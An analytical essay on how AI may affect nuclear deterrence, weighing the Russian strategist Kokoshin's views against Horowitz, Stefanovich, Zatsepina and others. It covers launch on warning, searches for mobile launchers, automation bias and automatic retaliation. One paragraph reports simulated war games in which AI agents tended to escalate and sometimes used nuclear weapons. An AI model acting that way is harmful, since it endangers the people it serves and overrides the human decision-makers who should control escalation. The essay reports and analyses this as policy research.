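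The leaders now have an apparent cyberattack on their missiles, an estimate of 80% and a lost submarine. They may also believe that the opponent's software finds targets and plans strikes faster than before, which would make waiting seem more dangerous. This effect, also an inference, would add to the pressure that launch on warning already creates. The decision falls to the narrow circle Kokoshin describes, whose members are frightened, tired and anxious not to lose face, and they could launch even if no one has handed the decision to a machine.

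Kokoshin's remedy here would be a call between the two chiefs of staff. The call would help a great deal with the hostile code, because the officer who answers should be able to find out whether their own side planted it. It would help less with the submarine, because the officer can truthfully say that nobody ordered the attack but may not know why the drone made it, and the Russian chief of staff would have only minutes to decide whether to believe the denial.

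## Do other analysts expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence?

Many analysts expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, but they disagree about how and under what conditions. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, concludes that more AI would not bring more stability in today's circumstances. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, argues that new technologies cannot be labelled strictly stabilising or destabilising, because much depends on how governments use them. Horowitz thinks the effect depends mainly on how confident a country is that it could strike back after an attack. He adds that armed forces have only begun to introduce AI into their nuclear systems, so there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

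Neither Horowitz nor Stefanovich discusses Kokoshin. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) does, in a survey of Chinese and Russian military writing. It cites a 2020 article of his on military technology and world politics, published in the bulletin of Russia's Academy of Military Sciences and separate from his *Voprosy Filosofii* article of the same year, to support the statement that Russians see AI as both a tool of deterrence and a threat to it. This citation is the clearest sign that he has connected AI with deterrence in print. But he shares the citation with another author, and the sentence it supports is about information security, which fits the idea that he treats AI as part of the cyber problem.

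### Could AI find the hidden missiles?

Kokoshin considers a disarming strike on Russia pointless, but according to Puranen and Kukkola, other Russian military writers think AI could make disarming and decapitating strikes a real possibility. The European Leadership Network reports that some also worry that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts.

Horowitz describes how such a search might work. Drones would watch an opponent's mobile launchers, and software would combine their pictures with other intelligence fast enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, would report passing submarines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Lieutenant General Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines could weaken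 a country's confidence that it could retaliate.

Horowitz also explains why the search might fail. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they moved. An American land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. In that time a launcher driving at 40 km/h could travel up to 20 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even the known passages would take a huge number of sensors.

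Even an attacker that could find most mobile launchers might fail to destroy them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each. On average ten would survive, and if the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The chances may not be independent, because software that could detect launchers under one kind of camouflage would expose every launcher that used it.

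Kokoshin is therefore probably right about disarming strikes for now. AI has often improved faster than experts expected, but better software won't stop launchers from moving or make seawater transparent to radio. Russia's leaders might still fear that an opponent could see their launchers, and that fear would make launch on warning more attractive whether or not the opponent could carry out a disarming strike.

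### Would leaders have more time to decide?

In an earlier article for RIAC, Stefanovich writes that AI in early warning could estimate the scale and source of an attack and the attacker's possible intentions, predict the damage, and help planners move forces out of danger. Horowitz says that recognising a launch faster could give leaders more time to think, which would reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false alarm.

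Software can shorten the analysis, but the time saved is limited because a radar can't detect a warhead until it rises above the radar's horizon. Still, Russia would have so little time left after confirming a submarine-launched attack that even two extra minutes would help, though much less if the opponent's forces were also moving faster.

Horowitz worries about AI in early warning mainly because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train it. Developers would have to use simulated ones, and the software might fail when a real signal looked different. An opponent could also hack or deceive it. In 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American attack, the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, but a future officer might trust an AI system's warning.

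Experiments by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, which Horowitz cites, suggest that this is a serious danger. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not pointed out, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Stefanovich likewise fears that officers would remain in the nuclear chain of command but form their views solely from the machine's conclusions.

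Horowitz expects the danger to change as people's trust in the technology changes. At first people trust a new technology too much. Then accidents and disappointments may make them trust it too little, even as it improves, until they learn from experience how far to trust it. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability, and that trusting the technology slightly too little could be useful in early warning, much as Podvig argued in 2006.

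AI could also reduce the time for nuclear decisions even if no nuclear system uses it. If it speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it has time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this could push governments towards launch on warning, or towards giving local commanders advance authority to launch. But he notes that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, and that such a defeat need not undermine deterrence. This argument is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command networks.

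### Automated or automatic?

Russian officials and military writers mostly share Kokoshin's concern for human control, and some are more specific about it than he is. Vasily Burenok, a retired major general and one of Russia's leading writers on military AI, separates automation from what he calls "intellectualization". *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) explains that Burenok reserves the term AI for systems that learn and can make decisions under great uncertainty, from incomplete information. He says that combat situations don't repeat, so it is practically impossible to write algorithms for every case, and for now automation therefore only prepares information for a commander. He also warns that letting a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is very risky.

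Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, describes the system that delivers launch orders as automated but not automatic, meaning that it needs human input and doesn't act by itself, according to the study notes on the European Leadership Network paper. Yury Anoshko, who heads a company involved in early warning, wants humans to make any decision based on warning data because a software error could have irreversible consequences, according to the same notes. He mentioned the film *Terminator* as a warning.

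The notes are second-hand, but a published extract from the European Leadership Network paper supports one of their examples. In March 2022, equipment automatically detected a North Korean launch. According to the extract, which doesn't name the speaker or the country, personnel analysed the missile's flight and then made the final decision on whether the launch was valid. Experts from a Defence Ministry research centre took a similar position in a 2021 statement that Zatsepina quotes. They wanted Russia to use AI to analyse the military situation when considering the use of nuclear forces, and to leave the final decision to the relevant officials.

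The Soviet Union designed Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leadership. In most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, the system would detect a nuclear attack and then check for a response from the General Staff. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Analysts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In his earlier article, Stefanovich insists that a human always remains in the chain. But he considers fully automatic retaliation technically feasible, and thinks governments may again consider handing such authority to machines if strategic stability deteriorates rapidly.

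Defense One (2021) reported on a paper suggesting that Russia might put AI into nuclear command to convince the United States that killing Russia's leaders would not prevent retaliation. Kokoshin wants launch on warning to deter the same kind of strike. With automatic retaliation, leaders could wait out a doubtful alarm, knowing that a response would follow even if they died. But if the system wrongly registered them as dead, it could start a nuclear war that nobody was in a position to stop.

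Several governments have committed to keeping nuclear decisions under human control. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries that have said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. Russia is not on his list, although in May 2024 an American official urged Russia and China to make such a statement.

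Stefanovich calls the American campaign for human control "rather cynical", because the United States is also interested in using AI in the nuclear sphere. The charge is only partly fair, since a government can use AI to process warning data and still leave the launch decision to a person. But most of these commitments don't address the risk that a president with sole authority to launch will act on a machine's mistaken estimate.

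### What Russia is building

Most of the public evidence on Russian military AI concerns conventional war. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia's attempts since the early 2000s to build one automated command system to link sensors, commanders and weapons. The war in Ukraine has shifted the effort towards smaller tools. With one, Glaz/Groza, a drone operator marks a target on a screen, and the software sends the target's coordinates to a second device that calculates how the artillery should fire. This has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

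In the larger system, AI is supposed to forecast things like the speed of an advance and likely losses, and help generate courses of action, while the commander decides. Russian military writers rate their technology for recognising images and other sensor signals at 6 to 9 on a nine-point readiness scale, but text analysis at only 1 to 3.

The difference matters for the claim that AI can reduce the fog of war. Recognising bombers at an airfield mainly takes image analysis, but working out why they are there may require software that interprets orders, intercepted messages and political statements, which is where Russia was weakest. The gap may close quickly, because Russian developers already adapt freely available language models from abroad, including China's Qwen and France's Mistral.

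CSIS also provides good evidence for Kokoshin's observation that armed forces increasingly borrow civilian technology. Russian soldiers used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to mark targets and artillery positions. In early 2025 a version with spyware spread among them and sent out their locations and files.

There is much less evidence about nuclear forces. Stefanovich wrote in an earlier article that elements of AI already support decisions about managing these forces, but the article's concrete examples are modest. One is a proposed system for supplying mobile missile units. Another is a neural network that predicts how long missile-system components will last, which its developers tested on air conditioners.

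### Who would take risks with AI?

If Kokoshin is right that Russia's forces would survive a first strike, Horowitz's argument implies that Russia will be careful with AI, because a country that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system. Countries may accept the risk of using such a system if they fear losing their weapons or leaders, and Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States.

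Horowitz is less reassuring about Russia, which he thinks may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict because it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces. This could explain its interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Such weapons could make retaliation more certain because they can wait at sea or in the air far longer than a crew could, but they would have nobody on board to correct a mistake.

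He also expects authoritarian leaders to be more willing to take risks with nuclear AI. They often distrust their own officers, and automation would leave fewer people able to refuse an order. But leaders who want to keep all power for themselves may not want to give any to a machine.

The theory is hard to test on Russia, which may be confident about its missiles but anxious about its command posts. The theory could then explain either caution or recklessness. A proper test would require measuring a government's confidence without inferring it from how the government uses AI.

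### Do both sides mean the same thing by deterrence?

Zatsepina argues that AI's effects depend on the strategic assumptions of the people who build and use it. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it suggests active measures as well as a threat of punishment. She fears that software built on one side's assumptions will misread the other side's signals. This could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which one side deliberately takes a step that it doesn't expect the other to see as escalation.

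Kokoshin's view that deterrence should also compel an opponent supports her description of Russian thinking. Russia could make one of the "strategic gestures" he recommends by sending its mobile launchers out of their bases to show resolve. If Western software classified this as a step towards launching, it would raise the estimated likelihood of an attack, and Western forces might then go on alert. Even if every system worked as designed, Russian software could classify that alert as preparation for a first strike.

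Her argument applies better to programs that estimate an opponent's intentions than to those that recognise a missile's exhaust plume, because only the first kind needs a theory of deterrence. Her study is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into nuclear decision-making. The most direct evidence she cites is a set of simulated war games by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which AI agents tended to escalate and in some cases used nuclear weapons. She acknowledges that such experiments are limited and stylised.

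AI might instead help each side understand the other. Zatsepina reports proposals to use it to explore more scenarios, clarify an adversary's motives and red lines, and train leaders for crises. She argues that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms and mutual trust, which rarely exist. Those conditions seem too strict for training, since a government can rehearse a crisis without its opponent's cooperation. But the software would still have to model Russian intentions from incomplete evidence, and under its 2024 nuclear policy Russia deliberately keeps opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

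Some remedies need less trust. Stefanovich suggests a shared glossary and statements by individual governments about which uses of new technology they would never accept. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement on encounters at sea. It would complement the contacts between officers that Kokoshin recommends, because a chief of staff who says that a drone malfunctioned is easier to believe if the two sides have already shared information about such drones.

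### China's different expectations

Puranen and Kukkola find that Chinese military writers expect far more from AI than Russian ones. The Chinese writers foresee a new form of warfare in which people and machines command together, and a chance for China to overtake the United States. The Russian writers usually give AI a supporting role in command and see it more as a threat than an opportunity. Kokoshin's doubts about military revolutions are therefore fairly typical of Russian thinking, though their survey covers published debates, which don't always match what armed forces do.

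Pang Hongliang, a Chinese author, expects autonomous weapons to make war cheaper and politically easier, so that governments will use force more readily. But he thinks great powers could fight limited wars, mainly with robots and far from cities, and find escalation easier to manage. Kokoshin and his co-authors would probably disagree, since they doubt that anyone could contain even a regional war between great powers. Pang may still be right that losing a robot creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew.

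Kokoshin expects China's growing arsenal to complicate deterrence. If Horowitz is right that governments confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to automate their response, the build-up could make China more careful with AI, because its forces would be more likely to survive an attack. It could have the opposite effect in Russia or the United States if either became less sure of its own ability to retaliate.
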